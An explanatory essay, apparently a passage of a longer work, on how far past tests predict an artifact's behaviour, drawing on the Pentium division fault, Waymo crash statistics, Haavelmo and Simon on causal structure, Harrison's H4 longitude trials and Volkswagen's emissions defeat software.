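Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust. In each pair, the result changes. For a decision with ten conditions, a tester might need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

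This method would catch a software version of the jamming lamp. Its program must contain a condition such as "if the count has reached 1,000, ignore the button". After a test of ten presses, the measurement would show that this condition had never been true. The testers would then have to ask why it was there, and they wouldn't need to press the button another 990 times to find it.

But the method gives no failure rate, and it can't reveal a line that the programmer should have written and didn't. Ashmore argues that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk when they could have measured reliability. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, does recommend statistical testing, with the caveat that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, since a statistical test can expose a fault in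 code that every reviewer thought was correct.

Measuring which lines of code have run does little to reveal a wrong number in a table. A single division may run the instruction that reads the table but leave most of the table's entries untested. In 1994, Intel had to deal with a fault of this kind in its Pentium processor.

### One faulty chip, two estimates

The Pentium divided numbers using a built-in table of 1,066 entries, five of which were missing. Most divisions never used the missing entries, so the chip usually gave the right answer. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed the fault when he added up the reciprocals of a huge number of primes and the totals did not agree.

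Intel said that only about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers would give an inaccurate result, and that an average spreadsheet user might encounter one every 27,000 years, which implies roughly a thousand divisions a day. IBM, which sold computers with Pentium chips, estimated that a spreadsheet user might encounter an error every 24 days, and it stopped shipping those computers.

Intel and IBM were describing the same fault in the same chip. IBM assumed about 4.2 million divisions a day, over four thousand times as many as Intel. It also thought that the numbers in real spreadsheets would cause errors about once in 100 million divisions, ninety times as often as random numbers. Together, these two assumptions account for nearly all of the difference between the two companies' estimates.

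Each company had a commercial interest in its answer, since IBM also made processors that competed with Intel's. But IBM was right that the numbers people divide are not random. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, found that errors were much more common with numbers slightly below a whole number, such as 4.999999. Computers often produce such numbers when they round decimals. A test with random numbers would have given a good estimate of the error rate for random numbers, but not of the rate in actual use.

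A year earlier, Littlewood and Strigini had written more generally that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) applies the same idea in practice. It says that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit about which ones it covers. For the Pentium, "one error in nine billion random divisions" was such a claim, while "one error in 27,000 years" depended on guesses about how customers would use the chip.

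Knowledge of the design helped even people who had no access to Intel's drawings. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, used a few reported errors and his knowledge of how such circuits divide to work out what was probably wrong. He then found a much worse case than those already reported, in which the Pentium gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Someone trying random numbers would have been very unlikely to find that pair.

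### What the record of driverless cars settles

Driverless taxis now provide a record from actual service, and it is long enough to answer some questions. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts in the last two columns follow from the reductions that Waymo reports:

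| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

Chance can't explain these differences. Three serious crashes is a small number, but a standard calculation gives an upper limit of about nine for the number Waymo's underlying rate would produce over that distance, which is still far below 58.

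These are the company's own figures, though they are based on public crash reports that federal rules require. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers have, and 81 per cent fewer that cause injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. The researchers first had to make the records comparable, because people often don't report a scraped bumper, while driverless car companies had to report almost any contact. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving various companies' driverless cars, the researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent to the police.

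The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish how far their cars drive. A count of crashes means little without that distance. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Waymo also put many more cars on the road over that time, so the count could have tripled even if each car drove as safely as before.

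The same number of crashes can be stronger evidence in one city than in another. In Los Angeles, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in 67 million miles, where human drivers would have had about ten. At the human rate, the chance of none would be e⁻¹⁰, or less than one in 20,000. Waymo also reported none in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. The chance of none at that rate is 30 per cent, so the result is very weak evidence about serious crashes there. Crashes that cause any injury are more frequent, and Waymo's lower rate of those in Atlanta is already statistically significant.

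Deaths are still too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Human drivers have a fatal crash roughly once in every hundred million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human one. The calculation applies the 3/n rule to the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per hundred million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven about that far, but with at least one death.

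The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo. In San Francisco, one person died in a collision of at least six vehicles, including an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas, a multi-vehicle crash killed a pedestrian in August 2026. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of them. Leaving them out of a comparison with human drivers would mean also leaving out deaths that human drivers were involved in but did not cause, and the public mileage data don't allow a rate to be calculated for blameless drivers.

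If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were half the human rate, it would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles to show this with the usual 95 per cent interval. Over that distance, one would expect sixteen fatal crashes at the human rate and eight for Waymo. With fewer miles, the difference could easily be luck. At its current pace of more than four million miles a week, Waymo would need roughly another six years. The company says it does not yet have enough miles to report on deaths separately.

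The comparison also omits some harm that a driverless car can cause. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police records of human crashes don't normally count the other cars nearby. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash that this rule may exclude. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a lane. A driver who tried to go round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. If nothing touched the Waymo, as seems likely from this account, the crash would not count in the comparison.

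That crash would not have counted anyway, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, and in May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data* (2026), a report on the news site Tucson.com. The figures also provide little evidence about driving in snow, which rarely falls in the cities they cover.

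Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software releases, because each release has too few on its own. The results describe the average performance of all those releases, including ones the company has since replaced.

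## What happens to a prediction when the artifact or its surroundings change?

A prediction from past performance assumes that whatever produced the record will stay the same. Nobody can tell from Waymo's mileage figures alone whether its next software release will be as safe as the last one, or how its cars would perform in snow. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo also used a car to explain this problem in 1944.

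### Haavelmo's car

Suppose someone tests a car's speed on a flat, dry road. He can find a very accurate relation between how far the driver presses the accelerator and the top speed the car reaches, and this may be all he needs to drive at a chosen speed. But Haavelmo would not advise anyone who wanted to understand cars to spend time on such measurements. They don't explain how the mechanism works, and the relation may fail as soon as any working part changes. It may also fail on a hill or in mud, conditions the tests didn't cover.

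Haavelmo said that such a relation has very little autonomy, a term he took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch. A relation's autonomy is the degree to which it still holds when other parts of the system or its surroundings change. The relation between accelerator and speed holds only while the fuel supply, gears, tyres and road stay the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they describe how some parts of the car work whatever happens in the others.

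Haavelmo also defined autonomy more exactly. A relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger share of the structures that the system might conceivably have. Nobody can calculate this share for a real car without first deciding which changes are conceivable and how much weight to give each, and Haavelmo admitted that finding autonomous relations is an art. But his definition distinguishes autonomy from persistence. A relation with little autonomy can hold for decades if nothing it depends on changes, so a long record is evidence only about the changes that occurred during that time.

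### Two cars that pass the same test

Suppose a car's steady speed is kT/r, where T is the throttle setting, k is the strength of the engine and r is the resistance to the car's motion. If car B has twice the engine strength and twice the resistance of car A, the two cars go at the same speed at any given throttle setting, so speed tests can't distinguish them.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Engine strength k | 20 | 40 |
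| Resistance r on the flat | 10 | 20 |
| Speed per unit of throttle, on the flat | 2 | 2 |
| Speed per unit of throttle, on a hill that adds 10 to r | 1 | 1.33 |
| Speed per unit of throttle, on the flat with a new engine of strength 30 | 3 | 1.5 |

On a flat road, the two cars behave identically at every throttle setting, so a tester can learn only the ratio of k to r there. On the hill, car B is a third faster. The same new engine makes one car faster and the other slower, which nobody could have predicted from the flat-road tests.

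In a discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker suggested that the link between an old economic regime and a new one may be a parameter that keeps its value in both, rather than the average result observed under the old one. Here, k, unlike the figure of 2, keeps its value when the car leaves the flat road for the hill.

One remedy is to measure k and r separately. A mechanic can put the engine on a test stand to find k. He can find r by weighing the car, letting it coast out of gear and timing how quickly it slows down. He can then predict its speed on any hill if he knows how much resistance the hill adds. This works only if he can disconnect the parts, or at least stop one from acting while he measures another.

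The other remedy is to drive up the hill. This takes no theory, but the tester must have access to a hill before he has to decide, and a failure there must be tolerable. The result applies only to that hill, unless he also knows that it added 10 to the resistance. In that case, if the car's speed per unit of throttle is s on the flat and h on the hill, the formula gives r = 10h/(s − h). This is 10 for car A and 20 for car B, and k follows from the ratio. He can therefore calculate both internal values from two outside tests, provided the formula is right.

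The simple formula treats the hill as extra friction, which isn't quite right, because gravity pulls a car back with a force that does not grow with its speed. If that pull is 100, car A's speed on the hill is (20T − 100)/10. At a throttle setting of 10 this gives a speed of 10, the same as the simple formula. At a setting of 20 it gives 30, while the simple formula predicts 20. Even a mechanic who had measured k and r perfectly would therefore underestimate the speed by a third at the higher setting. A single trial at the lower setting would have seemed to confirm the simple formula, but trials at both settings would have revealed the error.

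### Simon on causal order

Records of ordinary use can mislead even more than speed tests. Suppose the driver of car A always keeps to a speed of 20. By the simple formula, he sets the throttle at 10 on the flat and 20 on the hill. His logbook shows the throttle doubling while the speed stays the same, so someone with only the logbook might conclude that the accelerator does nothing. But if the driver pressed it to 20 on the flat, the car would do 40. Frisch said that a relation found this way describes a "routine of change", which holds only while everything keeps moving together as it did before.

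Simon took up this problem in "Causal Ordering and Identifiability", a chapter in the Cowles Commission's *Studies in econometric method* (1953). The Commission was a research group, then based in Chicago, that developed Haavelmo's ideas. Simon wanted to define causes by the structure of a set of equations. One first solves the equations that can be solved by themselves, then substitutes their solutions into the remaining equations, and repeats this until none are left. A variable is a direct cause of another if it is solved at an earlier stage and appears in an equation that determines the other.

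In Simon's example, the weather affects the size of the wheat crop, and the crop affects the price of wheat. One can work out the crop from the weather without knowing the price, but needs the crop to work out the price. The crop is therefore a cause of the price, and not the reverse.

The same method explains the logbook. In the speed tests, the driver sets the throttle, the road and the car fix r and k, and together these determine the speed. When he keeps to a speed of 20, that speed, r and k determine the throttle setting, which must be 20r/k. The formula is the same in both cases but the causal order is reversed, so the formula alone doesn't show the order.

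The difficulty with this definition is that adding or subtracting equations can produce a new set with the same solutions but a different causal order. Simon answered that each equation, or group of equations, has to stand for something that someone could alter separately. A farmer who plants drought-resistant seed changes how the weather affects the crop, but not how the crop affects the price. The essay *Herbert Simon's Causality* describes this as identifying causal structure "through intervention and invariance". Causal order therefore depends on facts about what can change independently, and a record in which nothing changed independently does not contain those facts.

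"Identifiability" in Simon's title means that the observations, together with what the investigator already knows about the equations, determine the equations' coefficients. On the flat road, they determine k/r but not k or r separately. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference*, complained that economists had then hidden these questions away for thirty years.

Even with the right causal order, a question about a change may have no single answer. LeRoy (2024), in *Reconsidering Causation*, gives a model in which one variable affects another and a third affects both. Suppose a car's speed is twice the throttle setting minus five times the softness of its tyres, and the heat in the tyres is the speed plus eight times their softness. The driver can slow the car by 10 either by easing the throttle by 5, which lowers the heat by 10, or by letting out air until the softness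 rises by 2, which raises the heat by 6. LeRoy calls causation "implementation neutral" when the effect doesn't depend on how someone brings about the change. When it does depend on that, as it does here, an evaluator who wants to predict the heat in a slower car has to ask how the driver will slow it down.

### Marschak's rule

Jacob Marschak, an economist who had directed the Cowles Commission, wrote a chapter in the same volume on when a decision requires knowledge of the structure. His answer, which Heckman (2010) calls "Marschak's Maxim" in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, is that many decisions require only some combination of the structural values that the proposed change will not alter. That combination is often much easier to find than the separate values.

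The two cars show how little an owner may need to know. If she stays on the flat, the figure of 2 is enough, even for predicting the effect of a tune-up that adds 10 per cent to the strength of any engine. Both cars will then do 2.2 per unit of throttle, even if nobody has tried the tune-up on either. For the hill, she also needs r, since the speed per unit of throttle with the original engine becomes 2r/(r + 10), but she can still ignore k. To predict what a new engine of known strength will do, she needs r but not the old figure of 2. Likewise, a treasury that had watched a firm respond to earlier changes in its costs could often predict the firm's response to a sales tax without learning how the manager sets prices.

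Simon proved a related result in the 1950s, while working on factory planning. Suppose a factory must fix its output before it knows the demand, and its loss is the square of the difference between output and demand. If demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the best output is 100. It is also 100 if demand is equally likely to be 0 or 200, though the average loss rises from 400 to 10,000. To choose the best output, the planner needs to know the average demand but not its spread. If running short cost more than having goods left over, she would need to know the spread too.

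Economists have checked some predictions from structure against experiments. In 1986 Robert LaLonde tried to recover the measured effect of a job-training programme that had chosen its participants at random, using standard statistical models and non-experimental data. Many economists concluded from his results that the models could not do this. Heckman replies that researchers often failed to check whether their models fitted the data from before the programme. When he and Joseph Hotz discarded the models that failed this check, the remaining ones came close to the experimental result. Heckman is defending his own side of a long dispute, but the check is easy to run and applies equally to machines. For example, if a model of a car can't reproduce the car's speed on flat ground, we shouldn't trust its prediction for a hill.

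### When people learn about the change

Haavelmo showed in 1943 how to predict the effect of a policy that no government had tried. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) explains that the method is to replace the equation that the policy overrides and keep all the others. Suppose households spend 60 per cent of national income plus a fixed 20, and firms invest 20. If income equals total spending, it must be 100, of which households spend 80. Now the government decides to hold income at 120. The economist replaces the equation that determined income with the value 120. Households will spend 92 and firms 20, so the government has to spend the remaining 8.

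The calculation assumes that households will go on spending 60 per cent. But a family that knows the government will keep incomes up has less reason to save for a bad year. If households spend 20 plus 70 per cent of income instead, they will spend 104, and the firms' 20 will bring the total to 124. The government would then have to take 4 out of the economy instead of putting 8 in.

Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, made this objection famous in 1976. He argued that the large economic models of the time forecast poorly because the relations in them changed when policy changed. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that economists measured under the old one.

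Something similar can happen when a machine changes. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis that had antilock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, with otherwise identical taxis that did not. The taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as the others. Observers rode along without knowing which brakes each taxi had, and they found that drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply and looked less far ahead. A track test could not have revealed this, because it would have measured how the brakes worked, not how people would drive with them.

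Lucas's remedy was to look for more autonomous relations by starting with what people want and can do, then working out how they would behave under the new policy. Suppose a household likes to spread any gain evenly over its remaining forty years. Ignoring interest, it will spend £25 more a year if it receives a single tax rebate of £1,000, and £1,000 more a year if it receives that rebate every year. An economist with records of only single rebates would predict £25 in both cases, but one who knew the household's aim would predict both correctly.

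This is prediction from purpose again, so it works only if people are well adapted to their goals and the economist knows those goals. A household that never saves, for example, will spend all of a single rebate. Lucas relied on John Muth's idea that people form the best expectations they can from the information they have. Muth worked with Simon on factory planning, but Simon spent much of his career arguing that people fall short of such standards.

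Economists in the 1970s began to call the underlying values "deep" parameters, but these may change too. A family that has lived on a higher income for ten years may want different things from a family that has just received its first rebate, in which case the policy has changed the preferences that were supposed to stay fixed. Haavelmo had already said that autonomy is relative, because more basic relations may lie behind any that we find. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, reported that economists had found few stable structural parameters in economic data and had yet to estimate any that stayed the same through actual shifts in policy. So even when a parameter is called deep, someone has to test whether it stays the same when policy changes.

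Pearl thinks Haavelmo's method still works despite Lucas's argument. If holding income at 120 also changes how much people save, the economist should include both changes in the model before she calculates an answer. That is correct, but she can include only the side effects she has thought of. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whom Pearl quotes and disagrees with, doubts that models are much use for policy because a policy may change many other things, "some envisaged and some not".

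### Do parts keep their powers?

Anyone who predicts from design assumes that the parts will behave in a new arrangement as they did in the old one, or as they did when tested separately. Cartwright examined this assumption in an earlier paper, *A Case Study in Realism*, which starts from Haavelmo's example of a car. She agrees that pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster. But the pedal is a small lever with no power of its own to move a car, and it does so only because of how the engine happens to be arranged. If someone rearranges the parts, the same pedal may do nothing.

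Cartwright uses "capacity" for a causal power that something has because of its own properties and carries from one situation to another. The Cowles economists estimated how strongly a price affects demand in one state of the economy, then used that estimate to predict what would happen after the rest of the economy had changed. She argues that this makes sense only if prices have a capacity to affect demand. The same goes for any scientist who studies a thing with as many outside influences removed as possible and expects the result to hold when those influences return.

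A car battery shows how a prediction can fail when the surroundings change, and how someone can repair it. With nothing else connected, a voltmeter across the battery reads 12 volts. The reading falls to 10 when a device with a resistance of 1 ohm is connected, and to 8 with a device of 0.4 ohms. The battery therefore doesn't supply 12 volts in every circuit. But all three readings fit a battery that produces 12 volts and has an internal resistance of 0.2 ohms, since the voltage across a device of resistance R is then 12R/(R + 0.2). The same two numbers apply in other circuits unless the battery is very cold or nearly flat, because both numbers then change.

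An engineer can expect a part to keep its capacity in a new arrangement if the arrangement affects the part only in ways her description covers. The description of the battery covers the current that a device draws, but not the temperature. She can find out which influences matter by testing the part in several arrangements, or by understanding the chemistry well enough to predict the effect of cold.

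The British econometrician David Hendry and his colleagues hoped to avoid the question. According to Cartwright, they looked for equations reliable enough to control an economy, without claiming that each term stood for a separate cause. A driver could do the same with a table of throttle settings and speeds for every kind of road, correcting it whenever it was wrong. Cartwright objects that science has no method for studying nature as a whole, so "we had better hope" that things have lasting capacities for our methods to find. This goes too far, since people do test whole cars and whole computer systems, and learn a great deal. Her objection is much stronger when someone wants to apply the results to an arrangement that nobody has tested. The driver's table doesn't cover a car with a different engine, so he would have to test that car or reason about its parts.

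### Inputs, surroundings, parts and repairs

In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) distinguishes applying a known result in another environment from forecasting the effects of an intervention that has never been tried. He thinks the second task requires a structural model, unless someone runs a demonstration programme that carries out the policy. For an artifact, it also matters whether its inputs, surroundings or parts change, and whether the aim is to predict its behaviour or correct it.

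If only the inputs are new, a record of past trials may be enough. A tester who has tried car A at throttle settings of 10 and 20 can predict its speed at 15 if he has reason to think that speed rises smoothly between them. He would have no such reason with a device that looks up its answers in a table. If the new inputs come from the same mix of situations as the trials, the number of trials limits how confident he can be. To predict the speed at a setting of 50, he also needs to know whether the engine can deliver that much power, which depends on a limiting property of the engine.

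We can predict how an artifact will behave in new surroundings by testing it there, or by knowing what has changed and which of the artifact's properties the change will act on. The owner of car A can predict its speed on the hill without knowing anything about the pistons, once she knows that the hill adds 10 to a resistance of 10. If the surroundings include people, we also need to know whether the artifact will change how they behave.

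When someone changes a part, the record of the artifact's past behavior applies only to the extent that the part didn't affect that behavior. To predict the new behavior, we need to know what the new part does, what the parts connected to it do, and whether the change affects them. With a resistance of 10, an engine of strength 30 should give car A 3 units of speed per unit of throttle. If the new engine is also heavier and raises the resistance to 12, the car will reach only 2.5. A program update can have a similar side effect, such as using memory that another part of the program needs.

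A repair starts from behaviour that has already gone wrong. Suppose car A now reaches only 1 unit of speed per unit of throttle on flat ground. The engine may have lost half its strength, or a dragging brake may have doubled the resistance. Both faults produce the same speed, but a new engine of the original strength will fix only the first. To tell them apart, the mechanic can let the car coast, since a dragging brake will stop it sooner and a weak engine won't. If he has spare parts, he can instead replace the engine and then the brakes until the speed returns to 2. For that, he has to know where the parts separate and what each one should do, but he doesn't need to know how a part works inside unless he has to mend it.

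## What have examiners learned by looking inside?

The Board of Longitude, which judged British schemes for finding a ship's position, insisted on opening John Harrison's sea clock even after it had passed its test. The Board wanted to know whether other people could make such clocks, which the test couldn't show. Examiners have since looked inside diesel cars and AI models for other reasons, and sometimes they could have learned as much from a better test from the outside.

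### Two voyages to the West Indies

An Act of 1714 offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude to within half a degree on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of time, or 30 nautical miles at the equator. Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, had worked on the problem since 1726. After three large sea clocks he built a fourth, now called H4, which looks like an oversized pocket watch. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* explains that its balance, the wheel that swings back and forth to keep time, is larger than a typical watch's and beats faster, five times a second.

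In November 1761 Harrison's son William took the watch from Portsmouth to Jamaica. To win the full prize, it could gain or lose no more than 1 minute 54 seconds in 81 days, according to *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica*. It lost more than three minutes, but most histories give its error as 5.1 seconds. The magazine Ocean Navigator traces that figure to a pamphlet that James Short, an astronomer who supported Harrison, almost certainly wrote. Observations at Portsmouth had shown the watch losing 24 seconds in nine days. At that rate it would lose about 3 minutes 35 seconds in 81 days, and Short subtracted this expected loss from the total.

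A navigator can correct for a watch's steady loss if he knows the rate, so subtracting it was reasonable in principle. But the Harrisons had not declared the rate to the officials before the voyage. The trial gave only a single total error, so anyone free to choose the rate afterwards could make that error as small as he liked. The longitude of Jamaica was also uncertain. Short's figure was wrong by nine seconds of time, which raises the watch's error to 14.1 seconds, and other works of the period were wrong by half a minute to a minute.

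In Short's favour, his rate came from observations at Portsmouth, and these would have to be wrong by about eleven seconds to put the watch outside the limit. But nobody could check whether the watch had kept the same rate at sea as on land.

The Board resolved that the experiments were insufficient and ordered a second voyage, according to its minutes in the Cambridge Digital Library. It also granted Harrison £2,500 because the watch was still "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public". In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), Harrison complained that the Board would not let him name anyone to check its calculations and kept them from him for three years. He said that two of the three proved nothing and the third supported him.

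The second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, avoided the main faults of the first. The Harrisons declared beforehand how the watch's rate would vary with temperature, and astronomers measured the island's longitude again by observing Jupiter's moons. After seven weeks the watch was wrong by 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 miles, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies* reports that the astronomers' longitude was 8.77 miles from the modern value, an error nearly as large as the watch's apparent one. Even if the two errors added together, the watch was off by only about 18 miles, within the limit of 30.

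### Does the clock work, or does the design?

The Board accepted the result but proposed to pay in stages. Harrison would get £7,500 after explaining the watch and handing over his timekeepers. He would get another £10,000 once other timekeepers had been made and had proved accurate to half a degree, as Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* records. With the £2,500 he had already received, this made up the full £20,000. Parliament made similar terms law in May 1765.

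The voyage to Barbados was good evidence that Harrison's watch worked, but much weaker evidence that the design worked and that others could reproduce it. The watch's accuracy might have depended on something Harrison did by hand and never wrote down, and more voyages with the same watch could not have ruled that out.

Harrison thought the Board had changed the rules after he had won. The Act of 1714 named one test, a voyage to the West Indies, and his watch had passed it. He said that before the second voyage, Lord Sandwich, the Board's president, had assured his son that nobody could take the reward away if the watch kept within the limits. The Board could reply that the Act also required a "practicable and useful" method, and that one watch could not guide a fleet. That was a good reason to want copies, but the Board should have asked for them before the trial.

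### Harrison takes the watch apart

In August 1765 Harrison dismantled H4 at his London house in front of six appointed witnesses, three of them watchmakers. Nevil Maskelyne, the new Astronomer Royal, also attended and took notes. Stanley (2024) transcribes those notes and Harrison's description in *The Principles of Mr. Harrison's Time-keeper*.

The witnesses learned why the watch kept time so well. A mainspring pulls harder just after winding than when it has nearly run down. H4 used a mechanism called a remontoire, in which the mainspring rewound a small second spring eight times a minute, and that second spring drove the balance with an almost constant force. A strip of brass and steel, riveted together, bent as the temperature changed and so adjusted the working length of the balance spring. In a common watch the wheels have a third as much power over the balance as the balance spring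 has, and Harrison had reduced this to about an eightieth.

The examiners also learned things that the voyages had not revealed. After the watch came back from Jamaica, Harrison had added a pin that made large and small swings of the balance take more nearly the same time, so the two voyages had tested different versions of the watch. The watch also did not run equally well in all positions. On the way to Barbados, someone who knew this had to set one end higher than the other and correct the angle as the ship leaned, so the watch passed the test with that person's help.

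Harrison warned that a quick twist in the plane of the balance might stop H4, as had once happened to a pocket watch of the same kind. While the temperature was rising, H4 might also lose a tenth of a second in three hours. Enough outside tests could have uncovered both problems, but the testers would first have had to think of twisting the watch or warming it slowly.

### Ten months at Greenwich

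In May 1766 the Board sent H4 to Maskelyne, who tested it at the Royal Observatory for ten months. It gained nearly 20 seconds a day from the start. Maskelyne concluded that nobody could rely on it to keep the longitude within a degree over six weeks, or within half a degree for more than a fortnight. In freezing weather he would trust it for only a few days.

Harrison answered that a steady gain does no harm, and that Maskelyne should have measured the watch's rate before judging it. Between 6 July and 17 August the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, or 16.9 seconds a day. Uncorrected, that gain would put a ship's longitude almost three degrees out. Harrison said, without printing his calculation, that once this rate was allowed for, the watch stayed within half a degree over any six weeks of the trial, except during the frost and when Maskelyne placed it in positions it would never take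 at sea. To stay within that limit, the watch could stray from its known rate by an average of just under three seconds a day.

Harrison was right about the first six weeks, when Maskelyne compared the watch with true time and made no correction. But Harrison calculated the watch's rate from the same ten months he was judging, which is also the weakness of the Jamaica result. For later periods, Maskelyne compared each six-week period with the one before. Harrison objected to that too, though it is close to what a navigator has to do, because a navigator can't know the watch's rate for a voyage he hasn't yet made.

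The two men also disagreed about why the rate had changed since Barbados. Maskelyne inferred that nobody could take the watch apart and put it together again without altering its rate. Harrison replied that he had altered the rate himself, in an experiment after the disclosure, and that otherwise the rate depended on putting one screw back in the same place. The record of daily errors fits either account, so deciding between them required knowing what Harrison had done to the mechanism.

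His complaints about the conditions are stronger. Maskelyne kept the watch in a glass-lidded box in a south-east-facing window and the thermometer in a shady part of the room, so the trial showed little about how the watch responded to heat. Harrison had also told Maskelyne that he had never tried the watch at freezing point. Maskelyne was hardly neutral, having long worked on the rival method of finding longitude from the moon. The Board's minutes need some care too. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* explains that they often rest on the notes of one person present, who from 1765 was in many cases Maskelyne.

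A better outside test, with a declared rate, a thermometer in the box and an examiner both sides trusted, could have settled whether H4 worked, but it would not have shown whether anyone else could build one like it.

### Kendall's copy

In 1766 the Board hired Larcum Kendall, one of the watchmakers who had seen H4 in pieces, to copy it for £450. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *K1*, he agreed to copy it "part for part" but had little faith in the design and would not guarantee the copy's performance. This made his copy a better test than a second watch by Harrison, which, as Harrison himself pointed out, would prove only that a man who had made one such machine could make another.

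Harrison had a grievance here too. The new Act required him to make more watches before he could claim the second half of the reward, but it did not say how many or how the Board would test them. When he asked to borrow H4 as a model for his workmen, the Board refused, saying that Kendall needed it.

Kendall finished the copy, now called K1, in 1769 and spent nine more months adjusting it. Wise (2015), in *Prior to Cook’s second voyage*, quotes the Board's minute that K1 agreed with H4 "in all essential circumstances". William Harrison thought some of the workmanship better than his father's. Captain James Cook took K1 to the South Seas from 1772 to 1775 and came to depend on it. On the way home he steered straight for St Helena, a small island in the South Atlantic, and reached it as planned. Ships usually found the island's latitude first and then sailed along it until they saw land.

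K1 was not accurate enough to use alone. Over about five months ending in June 1774, it fell 8 minutes 34.5 seconds behind its expected rate, an error of more than two degrees of longitude. Cook corrected it now and then by observing the moon. Maskelyne had recommended using H4 in much the same way.

The copy showed that another maker could reproduce the watch from Harrison's drawings and parts, at least if he was one of the best watchmakers in London and had the original beside him. It did not show that ordinary workmen could make such watches cheaply. Harrison expected the price to fall to about £100, but Kendall's simplified version, K2, cost £200. Royal Museums Greenwich reports that K2 never performed well because Kendall had left out the remontoire. One watch is weak evidence for that explanation, but the explanation fits what Harrison had told the witnesses. Marine timekeepers came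 into wider use only around 1800, after other makers had found simpler designs.

People also opened K1 to find out why it had stopped. It stopped at Greenwich in January 1772, and Maskelyne could not restart it by warming it at the fire. When Kendall opened it, the examiners found that a wheel had caught on part of the remontoire. The watch stopped again off Kamchatka in 1779, and a seaman who had trained as a watchmaker found dirt between the teeth of a wheel.

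### Diesel cars on rollers and on the road

Until recently, regulators approved new cars by running them on laboratory rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In these tests, Volkswagen's American diesels met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation.

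Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers. A BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, except when climbing hills. The BMW result makes it unlikely that faulty instruments or ordinary road driving caused the high readings from the other two cars.

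The measurements did not show why the Volkswagens polluted so much. A part might have been faulty, the engineers might have tuned the engine badly, or the cars might have been responding to the test itself. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly half a million cars at the end of 2014 for a software update. California's regulators then tested the updated cars on rollers and on the road, and still found too much nitrogen oxide on the road. None of the technical problems Volkswagen suggested could explain this. In September 2015, with approval of its new models at stake, the company admitted that its software recognised the test.

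Independent researchers later worked out how by examining the program in the engine's control computer, as Contag, Li, Pawlowski and colleagues describe in *How They Did It* (2017). The program compared how far the car had travelled, and in how much time, with the pattern of the official tests. If the journey matched, the engine kept to its cleaner settings, and if not, it switched to dirtier ones. The researchers then wrote a program to search for the same routine in about 900 versions of the software, and found it in more than 400, spanning eight years. The technical documents described the routine as related to engine noise, so an inspector who trusted that description would have overlooked it.

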